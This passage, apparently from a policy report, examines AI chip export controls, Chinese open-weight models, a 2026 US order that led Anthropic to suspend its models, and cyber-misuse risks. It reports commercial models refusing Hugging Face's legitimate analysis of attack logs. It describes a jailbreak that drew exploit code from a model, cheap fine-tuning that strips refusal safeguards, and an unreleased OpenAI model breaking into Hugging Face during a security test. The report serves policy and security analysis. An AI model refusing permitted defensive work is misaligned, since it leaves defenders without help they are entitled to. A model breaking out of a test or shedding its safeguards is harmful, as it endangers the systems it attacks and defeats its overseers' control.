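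The chip controls probably had only a small and indirect effect on the adoption of Chinese models abroad. They may have led some start-ups to publish weights, and they encouraged efficient designs that are cheaper to run, but they also left Chinese companies with fewer chips for serving foreign customers directly. American companies' own choices seem to have mattered more. Meta held back its largest Llama 4 model in 2025 and then reportedly planned to keep its next flagship closed, partly because Chinese companies were learning from Llama. This left developers with fewer strong American open models to choose from. OpenAI and Nvidia have since released open models, so Chinese companies' success has also changed what their American rivals do.

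### Beijing's second thoughts

Although Chinese companies are still short of chips, Beijing has begun to consider limits on open release. In July 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on foreign access to their most advanced models. The most restrictive option was to bar public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that officials considered applying the curbs to both open and closed models, and might also restrict funding for AI start-ups.

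Ten days after the Reuters report, Xi told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", as The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) recounts. The day before, Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which quickly overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on one popular coding leaderboard. Some observers concluded that Beijing had decided in favor of open weights. Webster disagrees, because Xi also called for AI to stay secure and controllable, and Chinese policy regularly requires both development and security without ranking them. Webster thinks officials could have stopped the release of Kimi K3 and chose not to, but have not yet decided what to do about future models.

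At the time, Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* found little firm evidence of a policy, only reports of meetings and an unofficial proposal from a group of legal scholars. By August, Cheung and Wang thought Beijing was settling on a three-level system in which companies could release basic models freely, the government would review the most advanced ones, and the most sensitive would stay in China.

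On October 16 China's Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would apply when a company puts a model containing restricted technology on servers abroad, but not when foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Most AI technology would remain free to export, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The proposal excludes anything already public, so it would not affect weights that people can already download. Companies had to start registering certain transfers immediately, while the public could comment on the proposal until November 15.

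The proposal partly matches the system that Cheung and Wang expected, in that it treats dangerous abilities more strictly. It would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The ministry presented the AI controls partly as a way to prevent misuse. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the ministry also called the wider revision, which includes biotechnology and solar power, routine and not directed at any country.

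In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS saw the draft as a sign that China might be moving away from its long support for open weights. Later events suggest that China still mostly allowed open releases. Z.ai made the weights of GLM-5.3 public while the proposal was pending. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account linked to state television said on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, concluded that Beijing isn't cutting off open models now but wants everyone to know that it could.

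Beijing also has domestic reasons to keep models open. A Chinese government plan for AI in manufacturing, translated by the Georgetown University research center CSET, sets the goal of a globally leading open-source ecosystem. Factories can adapt an open model to their machines without paying the developer or sending it their data. Beijing could preserve much of this benefit by letting Chinese companies share models at home while restricting foreign access to the most capable ones, though it would be difficult to keep widely shared weights inside the country.

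The proposed rules would make it easier to sell foreigners access to a model than to give them the weights. US chip controls have the opposite effect, because a company that sells access needs enough chips to run the model for its customers. If Beijing tightens its rules on weights while Washington keeps chips scarce, a Chinese start-up could find it hard to reach foreign users by either route.

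## What happened when the United States restricted AI models themselves?

Besides restricting chips, the United States has twice tried to restrict AI models themselves. The government never enforced the first attempt, a 2025 rule on model weights, so developers had little to adapt to. The second was a Commerce Department order in June 2026 that led Anthropic to shut off its two best models worldwide for 18 days. Rivals advertised alternatives and commentators predicted a move to open-weight models, but nobody seems to have measured a lasting shift. Neither restriction covered weights that developers had already published, and American law provides few ways to restrict those.

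### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, a week before President Biden left office in January 2025. In a BIS press release, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced AI within the United States and closely allied countries, while helping American AI spread elsewhere.

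The rule sorted countries into three groups. Companies based in a short list of close allies could get advanced chips fairly freely. China and other countries under a US arms embargo stayed under strict controls. The remaining countries, which made up most of the world, faced limits on quantity. According to the copy of the rule in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a license exception for small orders covered up to 26.9 million units of processing performance per buyer per year, or about 1,700 H100s.

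The rule also created the first US export control on model weights. A company needed a license to send unpublished weights to any country if training had taken more than $10^{26}$ operations. Companies based in the listed countries could receive such weights without a license if they stored them securely and outside the embargoed countries. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce issues interim final rule* explains that the control also covered weights made abroad if the data center that produced them used controlled chips. A French developer with Nvidia hardware could therefore have needed American permission to send its own closed model to Brazil.

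Few models were big enough to be affected. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models of the time, took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, so DeepSeek's V3, with 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens of text, took about

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24},$$

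or 3 percent of the limit. DeepSeek could have kept V3 closed and still not needed a license, so the rule gave it no reason to publish. Grok 4, which came out later in 2025, was about five times over the limit.

A developer above the limit didn't need a license if it published its model's weights. *The open-weight paradox* criticizes this exemption because the government can't restrict the spread of a model once its weights are public. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open ones, so one company's open release could loosen the controls on its competitors.

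But developers probably had little incentive to publish their weights. The rule controlled the weights but let developers sell foreigners access to a model on American servers. Only a company that wanted to put its weights in a foreign data center would have gained much from the exemption, and it would have had to give away a model that was very expensive to train.

Developers never had to make that choice. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations a year later, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit agency, although news reports often treat the announcement as the end of the rule. BIS formally removed most of it, including the control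 on weights, on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule therefore can't explain much of the growth in open models during 2025.

### Eighteen days in June

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defending computer systems.

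Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

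On Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required the company to get a license before giving any foreign person access to either model. The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

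On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Three days later Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos without a license. The letter also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, but it did not exempt Fable. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

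The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable was available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised the government early access to its most capable future models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. The best-documented adaptation to the order came from the American company itself, which changed its product and accepted closer government involvement.

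### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The government gave only a brief public explanation. It cited national security and, in the letter, a power to control items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the models' reported ability to discover unknown vulnerabilities and write working attacks gives that concern some factual basis. But Lutnick didn't explain why that risk justified cutting off every foreign person, including those in allied countries.

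Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor vulnerabilities. Anthropic thought applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases, because no company can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

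Anthropic later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found all of them, and every model tested could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack. If these results are right, foreigners could still get every capability shown in the report elsewhere, despite the order. BIS used the same test, foreign availability, to trim its 2007 list of controlled goods.

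Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the test covered only what Amazon's researchers had found. A more skilled attacker might have achieved more with the same technique. Since the government hasn't published its own evidence, outsiders can't tell whether officials overreacted or knew something more.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. The government's request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against this, though Anthropic had received an order rather than a request.

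### Does using a model over the internet count as an export?

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell one company privately that it needs a license for a particular transaction. BIS had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never used one to control access to an AI model.

The EAR treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But people who use Fable never see its weights or code. They send prompts over the internet and get answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it "a considerable stretch" to call this a release. Doing so would also contradict BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing.

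The government could reply that access gives away some of the technology, because it makes distillation possible. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. A programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the rules on releases to foreigners in the United States don't cover that version. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make sharing that version a controlled release, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make giving access to a model one either.

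Congress was already considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power, although legislators sometimes write bills just to remove doubt. The Commerce Department ended the order a week after Legion LegalTech sued, so the courts may never decide whether BIS had the power. BIS's November 2026 rule on data centers mostly avoids that question by controlling the chips.

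### How customers and other governments responded

In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) give the fullest list of responses and argue that foreign governments and companies learned from the order that depending on American AI is risky.

| What happened | When | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai released GLM-5.2, promising access without borders | June 13 | A release and its advertising |
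| Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen | June 14 | A release |
| The Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as free of export-control risk | By July 1 | Advertising |
| Chinese open models went from under 2% to about 61% of use among the top models on OpenRouter | Late 2024 to 2026 | Measured use, almost all before the order |

Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the three announcements were no coincidence. That may be true of the advertising and perhaps of the release dates. But Z.ai can't have built a large model so quickly, and Rio's must also have been nearly ready. Both models would probably have come out that summer anyway.

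OpenRouter's figures measure actual use, but they show a trend that began long before June. They also cover only the service's most popular models, so they can't be compared with the 13 percent average for all its traffic in the year to November 2025. A better test would compare weekly use before June 12, during the shutdown and after July 1, but no one seems to have published one. Any immediate shift may have been small, because customers who lost access to Fable could switch to an older Anthropic model or to OpenAI rather than to a Chinese model.

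Much of the other evidence is prediction. Fortune (2026) suggested a few days into the shutdown that it could greatly help open models, including Chinese ones. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). R Street Institute's *Model Panic* treats a boost to Chinese developers as having already happened. Palantir, an American defense contractor, encouraged customers to use open weights so that they could control their own future, but it may also hope to sell them software for using those models.

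Allied governments had more reason to worry than customers who could easily switch. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy, just as advanced models were becoming useful for defending computer networks. The allies' position resembled Europe's before Galileo, when it relied on a GPS signal that Washington could withdraw, except that this time the United States did cut off the service, briefly.

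A national AI model is harder to keep up to date than a satellite navigation system. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a country that can just afford to train one today would need 8 to 43 times as much money to train one of the most advanced models in three years. They therefore recommend that smaller countries secure guarantees of access to foreign models, pool resources with neighbors and keep the ability to run open-weight models on their own computers.

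That last option leaves a country partly dependent on Beijing, since many of the best open models are Chinese and China has proposed its own export controls. But a government that has already downloaded a model can keep using it even if it never gets the next version. Lawfare reports that countries such as Malaysia describe Chinese open models as "something you can control". That control is an advantage over Fable, but the description doesn't show that the June order changed anyone's plans.

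The order could also have hurt American developers' research. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that it locked out most engineers at leading developers, because by the figures they cite, up to 70 percent of these companies' technical staff were born abroad. This probably overstates the effect, because the export rules don't count citizens and permanent residents as foreign persons, wherever they were born. The June 26 letter also let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again.

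### Weights that anyone can download

Anthropic could obey the order within hours because the models ran on servers it controlled. A developer that has published its model's weights cannot cut off access this way. Even a model as large as Moonshot's Kimi K3 fits on one ordinary hard disk, and a court order against Moonshot would not affect the copies that other people already have.

Published software also mostly falls outside the EAR. Cheung and Wang wrote that Washington had no legal tool for controlling model weights. That was a slight overstatement while the unenforced Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations, and Commerce could try another letter like Anthropic's. Such a letter would have a stronger legal basis if it covered sending closed weights abroad, because the recipient would get the technology itself. To stop an American company from publishing weights, BIS would probably have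 to write an exception to its rule on published software, as it did for encryption.

The United States has even less power over foreign developers' published weights. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would make it harder for the company to buy American goods, but wouldn't stop anyone from downloading Kimi. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious chokepoint, since developers need them to train the next model and users need them to run it.

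The US government could instead restrict the use of Chinese models inside the United States, for example by telling American cloud companies to stop offering them. The Harvard essay considers a 2019 executive order on foreign technology a poor basis for the Anthropic order because the 2019 order targets imports, but that focus would make it better suited to restricting Chinese models. However, the 2019 order relies on an emergency-powers law that bars the president from restricting "informational materials", and a company could argue that model weights qualify. A domestic ban would also leave foreigners free to use the same models, so it might protect American data without slowing the models' spread.

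Many American companies oppose such limits. In the letter Nvidia published in favor of open weights, the signers also asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The letter had 25 signers at first and about twice as many a day later, including OpenAI and Google, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights open questions*.

The government's next policy also favored open release. In August 2026 it finished a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release, but exempted open-weight models. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that officials may have wanted more American alternatives to Chinese open models. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told AI companies they were considering extending the reviews to open weights. If the reviews ever become burdensome, the exemption would give companies a reason to publish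 their weights, much as the Diffusion Rule would have. The exemption is also backwards from a safety point of view, because open models need review before release more than closed ones do. A government can ask a company to fix a closed model after release, but it can't recall an open one.

### Are weights speech?

If weights are speech, the First Amendment limits the government's power to require a license for publishing them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether they are speech. The Bernstein case over encryption never produced a lasting answer to that question even for source code.

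Weights seem to have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code does. Programmers write and read source code, while a computer produces weights during training and nobody can read them in the ordinary sense. They work more like a machine part. But researchers publish weights as scientific results for others to check and build on, and people use the models to write and find information. A judge who saw encryption code mainly as a tool would probably see weights the same way.

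Americans may also have a right to receive foreign publications. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Someone who wanted to download a banned Chinese model could cite that case, but they would first have to persuade a court that a model is similar enough to a publication.

Vagle thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, whether or not model weights count as speech. When governments license speech, courts usually require clear standards, deadlines for officials and quick review by a judge. The order to Anthropic came in a private letter on a Friday evening, with no published standard for getting a license. A system with First Amendment protections would be slower but more likely to survive in court, and foreign customers could see in advance what might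 make them lose access.

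## Do these responses spread dangerous AI capabilities faster?

Open-weight models spread dangerous capabilities faster than closed ones, because anyone can copy them, remove their safeguards and use them unobserved. Attackers already use cheap open models to break into poorly defended computer systems. But export controls probably account for little of this spread. Most Chinese developers would have published weights anyway, and the chip shortage has probably made their models less capable. Almost all the public evidence concerns hacking, so it may not apply to other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

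### What a developer gives up

A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can screen requests, ban users and fix newly discovered weaknesses. It can also withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable in June 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses these options.

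The main safeguard left is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Anyone with the weights can undo it by training the model further. According to *The open-weight paradox*, this can take a few dozen examples and a few minutes. DeepSeek's V4-Pro rarely refused hacking tasks in AISI's tests, and when it did, the testers only had to ask again.

Closed models have a similar weakness if customers can fine-tune them (train them further on their own examples). *The open-weight paradox* describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, weakened the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper concludes that restricting open weights does not address the more basic problem. But OpenAI can inspect the examples that customers submit, close their accounts or stop offering fine-tuning, and nobody can do any of this once a model is on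 someone else's computer.

The developer of an open model also can't see who is using it. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent against about thirty organizations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that a few of the break-ins succeeded. If the group had run an open model on its own machines, the model's developer could not have detected it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns that skilled attackers may choose open models for this reason, so Anthropic's reports of misuse probably understate what the best attackers do.

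Developers also disagree about when publishing a model is safe. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found that safety practices differ greatly across companies and countries, and that there is no widely adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly.

### What others gain

Open weights also have safety benefits. Some safety research, including part of AISI's work, requires direct access to a model's weights, and outside researchers can't normally get the weights of closed models.

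Defenders sometimes urgently need a model they can run themselves. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the website's security team wanted to use AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commey (2026) recounts in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that the commercial models the team tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 on its own computers.

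The attacker was an unreleased OpenAI model running in a security test with reduced safeguards, so keeping a model closed doesn't guarantee that it stays contained. But the incident is weak evidence for publishing model weights. Hugging Face didn't name the models that refused, and nobody ran a controlled comparison of how much GLM-5.2 helped. A developer could also keep its model closed and give vetted security teams a version that refuses less.

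### How capable are the best open models?

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published its weights eleven days later. Between those dates, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the hosted version. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares K3 with GLM-5.2, which had been the best open model at hacking, and with the best closed American models.

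| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Full code execution on ExploitBench, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in a simulated network attack, out of 32 | 11 on average | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's computer. The benchmark also gives credit for earlier steps, such as crashing the software, so Kimi K3 could score 32 percent without completing an attack.

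The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse than the American models at this. One possible reason is that closed models tend to refuse to write attacks, so a developer who trains on their answers would have few examples to learn from.

The network test simulates a company with about 20 computers. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

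One success in ten is less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker can try many companies. If each attempt had an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%.$$

But ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate well. A true rate of 2 percent or 40 percent could easily have given the same result.

The simulated network was also easier than most real ones. It had no active defenders, triggering an alarm had no consequences, and its designers had deliberately left a route to the goal. The testers could run only some of their usual tests on Kimi K3, and its overall rating comes from ExploitBench alone, so the rating is quite uncertain.

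The testers also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would get less help with an attack than the table suggests. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom license, according to TechInformed, but a license is unlikely to deter a criminal.

AISI had separately measured how far open models lag behind closed ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched a closed model from nearly seven months earlier, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If it stays at four to seven months, defenders will have about that long to prepare after a new hacking ability appears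 in a closed model before a similar one is available to everyone.

That estimate may not hold for the latest models. Two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made unusually large gains in April 2026, and AISI doesn't claim that open models will match them as quickly. Closed models have improved further since then. On December 1, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated attack, in which the designers had planted no flaw.

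Open models are also much cheaper to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. AISI calculated these costs from advertised prices, which may not reflect what it costs to run the models. Still, if DeepSeek's efficiency is partly a response to the chip shortage, it also reduces safety, because methods that let the company serve more customers with each chip also let an attacker run more attacks.

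### Are attackers using them?

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using software frameworks that let an AI model find and exploit weaknesses with little supervision. Security professionals originally built these frameworks to test their own defenses. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that attackers combine the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorized access to commercial models.

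Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that it was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Some use older DeepSeek models, whose safeguards are easy to bypass. In one attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked the AI to find a way in, without explaining how. Ninety minutes later, the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send its own commands to a database.

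So far these attackers are doing familiar things faster. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that, according to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses were new and the tools gave attackers no ability they would normally lack. The attacks are easy to detect because they generate so much activity, though the agency warned that future frameworks might be quieter. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

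The NCSC's findings connect open models to real attacks but don't show how many attacks depended on them. The agency didn't separate attackers who used open models from those who bought resold access to closed ones. If open models disappeared, some attackers would presumably switch to resellers. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets also sell jailbroken and custom models.

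The timing suggests that the frameworks mattered at least as much as the models. DeepSeek had been publishing capable models for well over a year when the rise began, and attackers were still using older ones. The change that autumn seems to have been the spread of frameworks such as Artex, which the NCSC described as getting the most attention. The evidence is also very recent. On November 3, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that companies were finding far more vulnerabilities but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in their exploitation.

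### Who gains from an open release?

Withholding a model delays only people who can't get a similar one elsewhere. Commey bases a mathematical analysis on this idea. Sophisticated adversaries, such as foreign governments and organized criminals, might steal the weights, distill the model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign equivalent. Small companies and volunteer programmers who defend software may have fewer options, so withholding could delay them for longer. Opportunists, who attack only when it is easy, have hardly any other options.

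Commey assumes that each group has a constant rate $\lambda$ of finding a substitute. The chance that it still lacks one after $t$ years is then $e^{-\lambda t}$. Publishing the model gives it to everyone at once, so the capability that release adds for a group at time $t$ is

$$q\,e^{-\lambda t},$$

where $q$ is how useful the model is to that group. The table uses $q = 1$ and $t = 1$ year.

| Group | Assumed rate per year | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one within a year | Capability that release adds at one year |
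|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunists | Near 0 | Very long | Near 0 | Nearly 1 |

Release therefore adds more for defenders than for sophisticated adversaries, because more of the adversaries would have found a substitute anyway. But the difference is small and depends on the assumptions. Elsewhere in the paper, Commey's starting values make the model slightly more useful to adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95). With those values, release adds 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders. Release would add more for adversaries if the model were more than about 28 percent more useful to them than to defenders.

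The rates are also illustrative, since Commey didn't estimate them from data. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the rate is 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, and release adds 0.82 for adversaries but only 0.22 for defenders.

Even with the rates in the table, the case for release remains open because a unit of capability can do different amounts of good or harm in different hands. Let $\phi_D$ be the value of a unit to society when defenders have it, $\phi_S$ and $\phi_O$ the harm from a unit that sophisticated adversaries or opportunists have, and $I$ the cost of being unable to recall the model. Release is worthwhile on these terms only if

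$$0.50\,\phi_D > 0.39\,\phi_S + \phi_O + I.$$

If a unit does as much good with defenders as it does harm with sophisticated adversaries, and both values are set to 1, the defenders' advantage is only 0.11. Release would then do more harm than good if opportunists did even an eighth as much harm per unit as sophisticated adversaries. This calculation leaves out any harm from irreversibility and any benefits outside security.

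Attackers may currently get more out of AI than defenders do. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September 2026 that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker needs only one method that works, while a company has to test a fix and install it everywhere without breaking anything.

Opportunists may be a greater threat than their lack of skill suggests. In *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, Schneier argues that the long training needed to do serious harm usually also teaches professional ethics, and that AI gives people the ability without the training. Mishcon de Reya reports that Anthropic found evidence of unskilled attackers matching the technical level of much more capable ones. But Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3,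 so few opportunists could run it themselves. They would have to use a smaller model or rent Kimi K3 from a hosting company, which might notice what they were doing.

The assumption that opportunists have no substitutes is hard to accept when other developers keep publishing models. By July 2026 they could already use GLM-5.2, so the release of Kimi K3 gave them only its improvements over that model. If an open model of similar ability always appears about six months after a closed one, withholding the closed one delays opportunists by about six months. Commey's model can't represent this well because it assumes each group finds substitutes independently, while an open release gives every group a substitute on the same day. Each developer can also argue that its own release adds little because someone else will soon publish something similar, but if they all act on that argument, everyone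 gets the capability sooner.

### Releasing to defenders first

Commey also compares four policies: keeping control of the model, giving it to selected defenders before publishing it, publishing it immediately with safeguards, and publishing it with few restrictions. This fuller comparison includes benefits such as privacy and competition. Commey assumes that removable safeguards deter 62 percent of misuse by opportunists, many of whom won't bother to remove them.

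At the starting values, the best policy is to give the model to selected defenders and publish it with safeguards 1.72 years later. Publishing immediately with safeguards is almost as good. Keeping control is clearly worse, and publishing with few restrictions is the worst.

Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of other values. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 44 percent of them, defenders first in 31 percent, keeping control in 18 percent and few restrictions in 7 percent. These shares aren't probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of values considered. With a wider range, keeping control was best in 32 percent of cases, nearly as many as immediate release with safeguards.

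Giving defenders the model first helps only if they install their protections before adversaries find a substitute. At the starting values, they have a 72 percent chance of doing so with a 1.72-year head start and a 60 percent chance with six months. If defenders instead needed two years on average and adversaries three months, a one-year head start would be enough 11 percent of the time. Anthropic's release of Mythos 5 to a few partners resembles the first stage of this policy, and its value also depends on how quickly the partners can fix what the model finds.

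### What would have to be measured

Commey lists six quantities that a decision about release depends on and that nobody has measured.

| Quantity | Closest evidence so far |
|---|---|
| How long sophisticated adversaries take to get an adequate substitute | The four-to-seven-month lag measured by AISI, which compares release dates and not when anyone gained access |
| How long defenders take, and what it costs them | Hardware requirements such as Kimi K3's 64 chips |
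| How long it takes to turn access into working protection | Counts of software fixes, which don't show who has installed them |
| How many attackers only an open release would enable, and how much harm they would do | The rise in attacks reported by the NCSC, with no breakdown by model |
| How much extra defense wider access produces, and how the costs of attack and defense compare | Mostly expert judgment, such as Chismon's |
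| How often closed models refuse legitimate security work, and how long an exception takes | One incident, at Hugging Face |

Some of these quantities would be fairly easy to measure. AI companies could record how often they turn away verified security teams, and investigators could routinely report which model an attacker used. The fourth is harder to measure because it requires knowing what an attacker would have done without the open model.

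### The part that export controls play

The chip controls are to blame for this misuse only if they led companies to publish weights and those weights caused attacks that would not otherwise have happened. The evidence for the first is weak, and nobody has measured the second.

The controls also help slow the spread of dangerous capabilities. The open models that do best on hacking tests are Chinese, and their developers are short of computing power. With more chips, they would probably have built more capable models and still published many of them. Some might have kept their best models closed, as ByteDance does, so the size of this effect is uncertain. The effect may also be temporary, because the gap AISI measured between open and closed models narrowed from 2025 to mid-2026 even though Chinese developers were still short of chips.

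## Do these responses make AI development harder to slow or verify?

Adaptation to chip controls makes AI development somewhat harder to verify, mainly because more Chinese training will run on chips that no foreign seller can count. Better algorithms threaten chip-based oversight more, but most of them would have come without the controls. It is less clear whether the controls make AI harder to slow down. Supporters think a large American lead allows for caution, while critics think pursuing that lead makes both countries hurry.

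### What chips can reveal

Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train models above a certain size for a year. Each would want to check that the other was complying. Algorithms would be hard to inspect, since engineers can carry them in their heads. Chips are easier to check because a very large training run needs tens of thousands of them, they use a lot of electricity, and most of the advanced ones come from a few companies that keep sales records.

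Ansari assesses 20 ways of using hardware for such checks. Those available today work best when the inspected company cooperates. Cloud providers already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Software that analyzes power use, network traffic and similar signals has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Inspectors could also monitor a site's electricity use or detect its heat with infrared cameras, though a large climate simulation can look similar.

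Rivals would want something harder to fool, such as a meter inside each chip. H100s already count their own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and they are easy to tamper with. In one proposed replacement, thousands of tiny circuits spread across the chip each hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip calculates. When the allowance runs out, the chip needs a new license to continue. Ten thousand such circuits, with 40,000 transistors each, would add only

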